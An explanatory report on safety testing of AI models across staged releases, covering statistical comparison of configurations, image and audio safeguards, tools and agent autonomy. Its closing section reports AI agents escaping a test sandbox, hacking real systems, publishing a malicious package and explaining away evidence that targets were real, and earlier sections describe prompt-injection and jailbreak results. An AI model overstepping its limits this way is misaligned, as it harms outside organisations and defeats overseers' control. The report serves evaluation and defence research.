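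If the incident also suggests that the later configurations are unsafe, the code's other rules apply even during the six months, and the signatory may have to restrict or withdraw those configurations.

### Why "no significant increase" shows little

Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 hacking tasks, and the same model with a new tool solves 124, raising its success rate from 60% to 62%. With a different 200 tasks, the difference might have been larger, smaller or negative, so the testers need a range for the difference as well as a single figure.

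Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard method. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary from one sample of tasks to another. Here it is √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 4.9 points. The 95% interval is the observed 2 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about 8 points lower to 12 points higher.

That interval includes both zero and an increase of 10 points. The developer can truthfully report no statistically significant increase, but the test was too small to distinguish a harmless change from a serious one. With 2,000 tasks and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 1 point lower to 5 points higher. The developer would again report no significant increase, but would now have good evidence against a rise of much more than 5 points.

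The decision therefore depends on the upper end of the interval. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that in a non-inferiority test, the tester sets a tolerance in advance and checks whether the data rule out a worsening larger than that tolerance. For a dangerous capability, a higher score is worse. A developer with a tolerance of 6 points could reuse its old result after the 2,000-task test but not after the 200-task one. With a tolerance of 3 points, it couldn't reuse the result after either test.

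Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how much the choice of rule matters. In their example, an update lowers a model's true score by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. A company that releases the update unless it detects harm would release it about 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a company that requires it to pass a non-inferiority test.

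They also simulated an update that was harmful in just one of 32 areas, with 512 test examples in each. The "no detected harm" rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The harm was only slightly beyond the tolerance, so most of those releases would have done little damage. The result is still worrying because testers who check many areas usually demand stronger evidence in each, to avoid false alarms, and under the "no detected harm" rule this makes a harmful update easier to release. With a single area, that rule released the harmful update in 92.7% of trials.

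The better test often blocks harmless changes. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public digit-recognition task, it kept the old model in every run because there were too few examples to certify the new one. In a staged release, keeping the old model means leaving the new feature switched off. A company with a 200-task test will therefore be tempted to go back to asking only whether the test has detected a problem.

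Testers can narrow the interval without adding tasks by giving both configurations the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the new configuration solved 14 tasks that the old one failed, failed 10 that the old one solved, and matched it on the other 176. The interval would then shrink, putting the new configuration's score between about 3 points lower and 7 points higher than the old one's. Repeating each task also helps testers detect smaller differences. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, attempting each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

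Related tasks have the opposite effect. If 40 of the hacking tasks depend on the same software flaw, they provide much less information than 40 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for such groups could triple the standard error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes fuller statistical models that can also estimate how hard each task is. That could help testers see whether a small gain came from easy tasks or, more alarmingly, from the hardest ones.

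Testers also have to avoid retesting until something passes. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a developer checked 100 harmful versions on the same data and accepted any that passed. The developer released a harmful version in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when the test was corrected for the number of attempts. A team that keeps adjusting a voice filter and rerunning the same 500 prompts makes a similar mistake. It should save some prompts for a final test that it runs once.

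Testing can support the reuse of earlier results. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examines a way to speed up a language model by having a smaller model draft text that the larger one checks. An equivalence test for changes in either direction found that results with and without this method were within 3 points of each other in 25 of 27 comparisons. The test did not establish this for the other two, which measured general ability, although the observed difference was zero. The earlier safety results seem safe to reuse for the three pairs of small models in the study. Another pair would need its own check, but repeating the comparison takes much less work than a full assessment.

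### Small steps and a fixed reference

Even a good test can mislead if the developer compares each new stage only with the one before it. Suppose a model starts at 60% on 2,000 tasks, each of five later stages adds 2 points, and the developer's tolerance is 6 points. Every comparison falls within the tolerance, even though the score rises 10 points in total.

| Stage | Score | Interval compared with the previous stage | Interval compared with the original |
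|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | −1 to +5 | −1 to +5 |
| 2 | 64% | −1 to +5 | +1 to +7 |
| 3 | 66% | −1 to +5 | +3 to +9 |
| 4 | 68% | −1 to +5 | +5 to +11 |
| 5 | 70% | −1 to +5 | +7 to +13 |

Every stage passes when compared with the one before it, yet by the last stage the score has risen 10 points, well past the tolerance. Comparing each stage with the original would have shown a failure at stage 2. The developer should therefore keep the same reference until it carries out another full assessment. The configuration it assesses then can become the new reference, because the case for its safety no longer depends on its similarity to an older one.

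Appendix 2 of the EU code doesn't clearly prevent this kind of drift. Once a similarly safe model has completed the code's assessment, it could apparently become the reference for the next model, even if the signatory left out parts of that assessment because of the earlier comparison. Each step could then add a "minor" increase in capability. A careful signatory would compare each new model with the last one that had the whole assessment, including outside testing.

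The tolerance should depend on how far the reference model scores below the level where serious risk begins. If a developer thinks that level is 70% and its reference model scores 60%, a tolerance of 6 points leaves 4 points for imperfect elicitation and other errors. If the reference model scores 68%, the same tolerance would be unsafe because it would allow a score of 74%. A comparison alone shows only that two configurations are similar, so it offers little reassurance if the older one was barely acceptable.

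### Testing everything first or testing at every stage

A developer that knows which features it plans to release can test the full configuration before the first stage. It gives the model a code tool, a browser and plenty of computing power, switches off the safeguards, and measures the most the model can do. An acceptable result also covers the weaker configurations, as long as the weights stay the same and the test stays current.

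This approach saves time. The EU code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a full round at each of five stages would take about 20 weeks in total. Testing early also gives developers time to respond. A developer that learns in March that its model is dangerous with a code tool has until September to build safeguards, and can still release the text version in the meantime.

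A developer can rely on results from tests without a tool only if users can't add the tool themselves. This is easy to ensure in the company's own app, but an API customer can connect the model to a code tool in an afternoon, so the configuration without tools may exist only in the app. A developer planning to offer an API at the first stage should usually base its release decision on the results from tests with tools.

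The main weakness of early testing is that it can't cover safeguards that don't exist yet, such as a voice filter that engineers will write after the tests. The prototype tool may also differ from the finished one, and by the final stage the company may have retrained the model several times.

Testing at every stage avoids these problems because testers work with what users will get, but it doesn't always mean starting again. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases, including past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The software compares the results with earlier ones to look for weakened refusals or new leaks of private data. METR's example framework includes similar light tests before a developer grants a model new tools and after each round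 of post-training.

A frozen set, however, contains only problems its writers already knew about, so it will detect the return of an old failure but not a new route to harm. Repeated tests also give more chances for error. If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a harmful stage, and all five stages are harmful, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 23%.

Capability is best tested early, with every planned tool, because a high enough upper bound remains valid for several stages. Safeguards need to be retested whenever the release channel or the tools change. A short, fixed set of tests takes little enough effort to run at every stage, and it can show when an apparently minor update has made the early results unreliable.

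### One model through three stages

Suppose a developer releases a hypothetical model, Heron, in three stages that it planned from the start: a text chatbot in March, voice in June and a code tool in September.

| Evidence | Text, March | Voice, June | Code tool, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability, safeguards off | Fresh, with a prototype code tool | Reused | Fresh comparison with March |
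| Biological knowledge, safeguards off | Fresh | Reused, with a small spoken study | Fresh comparison with March |
| Safeguards against typed requests | Fresh | Reused after the frozen set | Fresh |
| Safeguards against spoken requests | Does not apply | Fresh | Fresh |
| Persuasion and emotional reliance in speech | Does not apply | Fresh | Smaller repeat |
| Safeguards on running code | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fresh, typed and spoken |

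In March, Heron solves 60% of 2,000 hacking tasks with the prototype tool. The developer judges that serious risk would begin at about 70%. Before any later test, it sets and records a limit of 66%, which gives a tolerance of 6 percentage points above the March score. It also tests how well Heron refuses dangerous typed requests.

Voice arrives in June with the same weights. The developer reuses the hacking result because the March test already included a stronger tool than voice users have. It also reuses Heron's scores on biological knowledge, but it doesn't know whether a spoken guide is more useful than a written one, so it has a few dozen novices carry out a harmless laboratory procedure, half with spoken help and half with written. Everything specific to speech, including the filters, is new, so the developer runs new tests on it.

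In August the company retrains Heron to use the finished code tool. Because the weights have changed, the March results no longer describe the model directly, so the company repeats the hacking tasks. Heron now solves 62%, and the interval for the change since March runs from a 1-point drop to a 5-point rise, which is within the tolerance. So far, the company has reason to keep its March conclusion about hacking and spend its remaining time testing the safeguards, including on spoken requests that lead Heron to run code.

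Then an outside group publishes a better way of prompting models to attack networks. The developer tries it on both sets of weights. The March version's score rises to 67% and the new version's to 69%. The difference is still 2 points, so the new version still passes the comparison. But both scores are now above the 66% limit, so being close to the March version no longer shows that a model is within the limit.

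The company can no longer use the March hacking result to justify releasing the code tool, so it keeps the tool switched off and begins a full assessment. It also has to reassess the two stages already on the market, because both relied on the same result. Heron's text and voice users have no code tool in the app, and a new test without one may show that those stages are still acceptable. If the company also sells Heron through an API, where customers can attach their own tools, it will need stronger safeguards there or tighter limits on access.

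## Testing a new input or output: images, audio and video

A new modality can make a model riskier in three ways. It can let the model do something it couldn't do before, weaken safeguards that work in text, or make a new kind of harm possible, such as a fake recording of a real person. OpenAI faced all three risks in 2023, when it added image input to GPT-4.

### GPT-4 gains image input

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and made image input broadly available in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company had already finished training the version with vision, GPT-4V, in 2022, and it used the months between the two releases for trials. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind and low-vision people, began with nearly 200 testers and had 16,000 by September. More than a thousand other early users tried the model over three months. A fifth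 of the prompts OpenAI sampled from them were general questions about a picture, including "who is this?"

OpenAI wrote new tests for harms that depend on images. It measured whether GPT-4V would name people in photographs, guess their traits, work out where a photograph was taken, or solve CAPTCHAs. By launch, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. OpenAI also adapted its text-only tests by replacing up to two words in a prompt with pictures and turning known jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) into images of text.

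OpenAI reused GPT-4's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats for GPT-4V because "image input does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" in those areas. The inference was reasonable at the time, since red teamers found that GPT-4V misidentified drugs from drawings of their chemical structure, merged neighbouring labels in diagrams and missed mathematical symbols. Because it depends on these weaknesses, the same inference would not hold for a model that reads images more accurately.

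### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the independent biological risk evaluator SecureBio helped make, shows why images matter for biological risk. It has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, many of them about why an experiment has gone wrong. They cover tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing lab work, and visual knowledge, such as how to interpret a laboratory image. Knowledge of these topics could help with both legitimate and harmful work, but the test excludes openly hazardous material. A model has to select every correct answer to a question, which makes guessing difficult.

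Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own sub-specialties, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release and later published the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Anthropic runs the virology test on its own models.

| Test-taker | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | *Reasoning4Sciences* |
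| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | *Reasoning4Sciences* |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |

The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the test. But the small differences between recent models mean little. When Anthropic updated its test software, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

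A model without image input can't attempt most of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had to leave out 172 of the 279 questions in its version because they require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the rest, close to their score on the full test, so the image questions don't seem to be much harder for people.

These figures don't measure how much ability image input adds. Without it, a user could still describe a photograph in words, and *Reasoning4Sciences* cites a study of 27 models in which text-only questions already showed the main trends. But a novice often doesn't know which detail to describe. Someone whose cell culture has died may benefit most from sending a photograph when they can't say what is wrong. A high VCT score is also only evidence of knowledge, and doesn't show that a novice could complete the work with the model's help.

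Developers could measure the effect of images more directly by asking each picture question with the image, with an expert's written description of it, and with neither. The difference between the model's scores with the image and with neither estimates what the new input adds. If the model does much better with the description than with the image, poor perception is limiting its score.

### When weak perception hides ability

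That last result should worry developers, because perception can improve quickly from one model to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times.

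The main score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each. Even one wrong answer lowers it sharply. If a model gets one variant right in five of its six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all correct is only one in three. The score for the family of four variants is the product of the chances for each variant.

On this score, the top nine models got between 83% and 97% on text-only families and between 64% and 89% on families with images. The results for two successive versions of Claude Fable show how fast the weakness can shrink:

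| Type of question | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and language | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Mathematics and following procedures | 70.8% | 83.3% |
| Spatial and positional | 33.4% | 74.3% |
| Vision | 30.5% | 62.4% |

Fable 5.2 doubled Fable 5.1's vision score but barely improved on reasoning and language. The 95% intervals for the two vision scores don't overlap. Part of the jump reflects the strict scoring, since single-attempt accuracy across the whole exam rose only from 85.7% to 93.4%. Kelly and colleagues didn't test dangerous abilities. But a developer might have found that Fable 5.1 was poor at diagnosing problems from laboratory photographs. If the model knew the biology but misread the pictures, Fable 5.2 could have made that finding obsolete without knowing any more biology.

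Giving a model more time to reason, a common method of elicitation, may not reveal the hidden ability. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points in mathematics but only 3.1 in vision. Testers can instead give the model an expert's written description of each image, which provides a rough forecast of what a model with better perception could do. The forecast may be too high, because an expert who picks out the important detail has already done part of the task.

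Testers also need to decide how much a model's unreliability should reassure them. Each model in the study had, on average, at least a 98% chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts at a family right. A person seeking dangerous help can ask again or take another photograph. They may not know which answer is correct, but if they can check the advice by trying it, a model that reads a picture correctly three times in four is still useful to them.

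Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made at least one model fail, and many of the images came from an image generator, so the scores don't represent performance on everyday pictures. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models did consistently poorly on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

### Refusals in text, images and audio

A model can get better at understanding images without getting better at refusing unsafe requests that include them. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 972 unsafe requests, both as text alone and as text with an image. When the request included an image, the refusal rate fell by 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and by 22% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Across four open-weight models it fell by an average of 32%, and two of them refused fewer than 5% of the requests with images.

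The researchers checked whether the models had failed to understand the requests with images. They had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two forms, and both judged that at least 97% of the unsafe pairs had the same intent. When models didn't refuse, 83% to 98% of their answers addressed the unsafe request at least in part.

Zhang and colleagues then looked inside the open-weight models. The refusal mechanism that the models had learned from text still worked, but most unsafe requests with images didn't trigger it. Further training to fix this raised refusals of such requests to 99% on average and reduced the models' performance on ordinary tasks by less than 2%. That is encouraging, though the developer would then need to recheck refusals of text requests.

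*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a weaker and less regular effect in ten models. Half of them refused more than 90% of openly harmful typed requests, whether the request came with a harmful image, a blank one or none. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of requests in text alone and 76.9% with a harmful image. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with an image, going from 85.6% in text alone to between 88% and 99% with any image, including a blank one. The two studies' results probably differ because the typed text in this one still stated the harmful request in full. A test that only adds images to existing text prompts could therefore miss the larger failures that Zhang and colleagues found.

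There is less evidence for audio, and it is mixed. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared models' answers to the same prompts in speech and in text. Microsoft's Phi4 gave more toxic answers to speech, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text, and the differences were fairly small. OpenAI had also found little difference between GPT-4o's refusals for text and for clean recordings.

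An average safety score can hide the harms that matter most for a particular product. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), most models that took spoken requests gave unsafe answers more often than their average on privacy and psychological harm, and less often on physical and financial harm. A company adding voice to a companionship app should care most about psychological harm, and the model's overall score would tend to understate that risk.

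Safeguards can also become too strict. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusals learned from text can be strengthened for images and video, but doing so without correcting for the new type of input made models refuse harmless requests. Developers therefore need to test with harmless pictures and recordings as well as dangerous ones.

A model trained to refuse requests for certain images may still accept the same requests in different words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to refuse to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The models refused most prompts that used the word "feet", but only one ever refused prompts that used a rare expression for the same thing. Developers can't test for expressions they don't know, which is a strong reason to check the finished image as well as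 the prompt.

### Harms that need a picture or a voice

Some harms barely exist until a model gains a new output. GPT-4o couldn't have imitated a user's voice without being able to speak, and Grok needed image editing to undress people in photographs. OpenAI gave GPT-4o similar image abilities in March 2025. The model could now produce photorealistic pictures and transform images that users supplied, according to the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025).

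OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers testing after several more generations of image models. OpenAI identified more convincing fakes of real people, places and events as the main new danger. It checks requests before generation, any images the user uploads, and the finished picture before showing it.

OpenAI tested these safeguards together, using prompts written to produce forbidden images. The table shows the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models, as shares of the prompts in each area.

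| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

None of the changes in the rate of unsafe images was statistically significant. The results are more useful for showing how much each category depends on blocking. In the sexual category, only about 0.6% of the attempts that didn't end in a safe image got past the blocks. For wrongdoing the figure was 22%, but far fewer attempts needed blocking. If OpenAI loosened the same model's filters at a later stage, the low rate of sexual images would be the first result to become unreliable.

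The system card gives no separate rate for fakes of real people, even though OpenAI named them as a new danger. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people fall under "Other", along with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and requests based on an image, though some may also appear under "Sexual" or "Political". The published figures therefore don't show how often a user can upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexual image, as users did in the Grok case.

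OpenAI also adapted its biological and cyber evaluations to image output. The model had to draw a picture showing its working and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither new model reached the High threshold, but OpenAI applied High-level biological safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI also tested its biological monitor on a new set of images and found it about as accurate as the text version, but published no figures.

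This clever reuse of a written exam covers a route to harm that text tests would miss, since a diagram can contain instructions. But a low score may only mean that the model writes badly inside pictures. The result also depends on what else is connected to the image model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 described a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and web search to image generation. With such a mode, another part of the system could work out the answer, and the image model would only have to draw it. The card for Images 2.5 doesn't mention testing that combination.

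### Building a set of tests

Most developers start by translating their existing tests into the new modality, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V. This takes little work and allows a direct comparison with earlier scores. It can also produce false confidence, because a perfect score on one kind of translated test is weak evidence of how a model will do on other kinds. OpenAI reported that GPT-4V and its refusal system together refused 100% of the requests in a set of text screenshots, but Zhang and colleagues found large gaps in newer models with requests that paired text and images.

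A text test converted to images or audio can make a model look safe because the model didn't understand the question. If the model gives an irrelevant answer to a blurred image or garbled recording, a grader may count the answer as harmless, and any unsafe behavior will appear only when the model's perception improves. Testers should first ask the model what the image shows or what the speaker said, and report refusals separately for the inputs it understood.

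Tests designed for a new modality start from what people can do with it. OpenAI learned from GPT-4V's early users that people would ask the model to identify strangers, which text-only tests would not have suggested. But early users are not typical, and volunteers testing a tool for blind people will expose different problems than teenagers using a photo editor will. The developer therefore also needs specialists who deliberately look for ways to abuse the model.

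Tests made specifically for images, audio or video also become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested typed chats with a set of difficult examples from real use, which it had introduced because models were scoring near the top of its older tests. For image input, it reran the set it had first used with an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. That set can't include problems that users have found since.

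Developers then need to test modalities together. A typed question such as "What can you tell me about her?" is harmless with a portrait of Marie Curie but invasive with a photograph of a stranger on a train, even though neither the question nor the photograph would fail a test by itself. Testers can pair each question with a harmless image, a sensitive one and a blank one. They need the blank image because a model may react to the presence of any picture rather than to what it shows, as Qwen3-VL-2B did.

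These tests can mislead if they cover only the combinations that are easiest to test. A model that accepts text, images, audio and video can receive 15 combinations. Order matters too, since a user may send a picture early in a conversation and ask about it ten messages later. Testing a few still frames from a video leaves out movement, sound and events between the frames. Testers can't cover every case, so they should choose the combinations that the product makes easy for users and state which ones they left out.

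A filter that reads only transcripts has to treat two recordings with the same words alike. Testers can look for pairs that should get different decisions, such as a sentence spoken in the product's approved voice and the same sentence in an imitation of a real person's voice. The filter will get one of them wrong, however well it scores on written examples, so the developer needs another safeguard that examines the sound itself. The filter also can't tell one silent video from another, because their transcripts are empty.

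When the harm is in the words themselves, testers should give the filter transcripts from the live system, including transcription mistakes caused by accents and background noise. Clean scripts will make the filter look better than it is. A grader that reads only transcripts, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4o, will miss the same failures as the filter. So people, or a model that can process the original sound and images, should grade at least a sample of the outputs directly.

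## Testing new tools and greater autonomy

A tool can make a model more capable without any change to its weights. A browser gives the model access to facts it never learned. Running code lets it check an answer and correct it. Computer use, meaning control of a screen, mouse and keyboard, lets it act, for example by sending an email it has drafted. Memory and longer runs let it follow a plan over hundreds of steps, but an early mistake can affect the later steps.

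### How much a tool adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such gains by estimating how much more training compute a model would have needed to do equally well without the improvement. Toolformer is a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Without them, it would have needed more than 20 times as much training compute to do equally well on some tests of facts and mathematics.

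Toolformer's developers had also retrained it slightly to use its tools, so tools alone don't explain that gain. LATS, a kind of scaffolding that needs no retraining, is a clearer example. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 on a programming test, although GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train. LATS used about 80 times as much compute per answer. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also noted that the gains are often narrow. For example, a calculator doesn't help with history.

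Browsing also helps with some tasks more than others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it helped somewhat with questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but made no visible difference on questions from OpenAI's job interviews or on replicating AI research papers whose code was online.

Giving a model a browser also makes its scores harder to interpret, because the model may find the answers online. OpenAI once reported that its o3 model with browsing scored 43% on a set of laboratory questions, but the score fell after OpenAI did more to remove such contamination. For hacking, OpenAI focused on results without browsing. These measure skill more cleanly, but ChatGPT agent's users did get a browser, and real attackers can look things up too. Testers can avoid this problem by writing unpublished tasks and leaving the browser on.

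### More computing for the same model

Developers measure a model's work in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models far more tokens per task than usual. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and kept each model's weights and tools the same.

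| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

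The two software tests gained little partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. HealthBench is the real exception, since its usual budget is tiny and raising it hardly helped. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

Being able to check an answer also affects how much models gain from repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. On TerminalBench, where the models could run code, this feedback made no significant difference, perhaps because the models could already check much of their own work.

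Models are much better at hacking when they can use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% on practice networks, and that the operator needs no special technical skill to get them.

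A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks, because the model runs out before it can finish. One of AISI's practice attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Limits on steps and time have the same effect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a hacking benchmark, stops agents after 150 or 500 steps, depending on the task, or after two hours. Such limits make it affordable to compare many agents, but an attacker can let an agent run longer.

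### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It combined deep research, which searches the web and writes long reports, with Operator, which clicks through websites for the user. It could also run code and connect to accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI used a new model from the o3 family, so the weights and the tools changed together.

OpenAI reran many standard tests and added new ones for what the tools made possible. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in nearly all of the critical ones, such as payments. But it refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator. To make the comparison of factual accuracy fair, OpenAI gave o3 a browser too.

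OpenAI treated the agent as High risk for biological and chemical weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several seemingly minor gains could together move a model past it. This was sensible, because comparing each stage only with the one before can miss gains that add up over several stages. OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, called the agent the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI then treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way.

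The classification brought extra safeguards, including a two-step monitor that checked users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A quick classifier picked out anything about biology, and a reasoning model then judged whether it was dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second step caught 84% of the dangerous content.

SecureBio's results suggest that the tools made the agent more capable, though the test had only ten questions. SecureBio chose very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Choosing questions that o3 failed gives any new model an advantage, but the agent did no better than o3 on 15 virology questions chosen the same way.

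The agent seemed to change during SecureBio's tests. It had been searching and running code at length, but it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and it scored below o3 on some questions. Those scores may come from a configuration that OpenAI never meant to release. Testers should therefore record what the agent did in each run as well as whether its answer was correct.

Other outside groups tried to bypass the safeguards. AISI found seven universal attacks, meaning methods that work on many different requests, and OpenAI patched them all. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so a failure in that monitoring could be serious.

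OpenAI also had people without a background in biology take one-hour quizzes on making two biological agents. The average score on one quiz was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI tested whether the agent had a large effect and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. P-values this close to 1 in such a test are fairly good evidence against a large effect, though a moderate one remains possible. The safeguards were on, so the results are weak evidence of what the model could do without them. OpenAI also expected a real attacker to need weeks or months, and a one-hour quiz can't reproduce such a long effort.

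*ChatGPT Agent*, a critique posted the week after the launch, objected that OpenAI had written nothing about misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions, and didn't seem to measure autonomy. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry counts OpenAI's coding and research tests as tests of autonomy, but those tests measure whether an agent can finish a long task, not how likely it is to overstep its limits along the way.

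### Instructions hidden in web pages

An agent that reads web pages or email will come across text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, for instance telling the agent to copy the user's private files to another site. OpenAI measured how often the agent resisted such attacks in its visual browser:

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
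| Irrelevant instructions | 95% | 89% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Making the agent fetch private data and send it out | 67% | 75% |

The newer agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse at protecting data. It also scored 99.5% in its text browser, but that test used artificial examples, whereas the 95% came from scenarios that red teamers had found. If attacks succeed independently of one another, even an agent that resists 95% of them has about a 64% chance of falling for at least one if it faces 20.

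These figures cover only the model. OpenAI also added monitors, required users to watch the agent on sensitive sites, and limited what the terminal could fetch from the internet. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker couldn't steal what was stored there. OpenAI gave no figure for how many attacks got past all these protections combined, and wrote that it might revisit the limits on the terminal and memory. Turning memory back on would give an attacker more to steal, and lifting the terminal limits would give them another way to send data out, so OpenAI would need to repeat the injection tests before making either change.

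### Tests that reached real systems

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 happened during tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a case in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and, over several days, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

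That case led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text.

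Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database. It published the package around the 1,400th of its 1,881 actions. A test limited to 500 steps would have ended while the model was still looking for a phone number to open an account with.

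In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had repeatedly described the systems they attacked as simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its surroundings as real after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless.

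Anthropic also had to revise a more hopeful finding about an unreleased research model, which had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. Anthropic had cautiously taken this as a sign that newer models might behave better, but when it reran the model from points in that attack, the model usually continued. A single good run is weak evidence of how a model tends to behave, especially over a long task.

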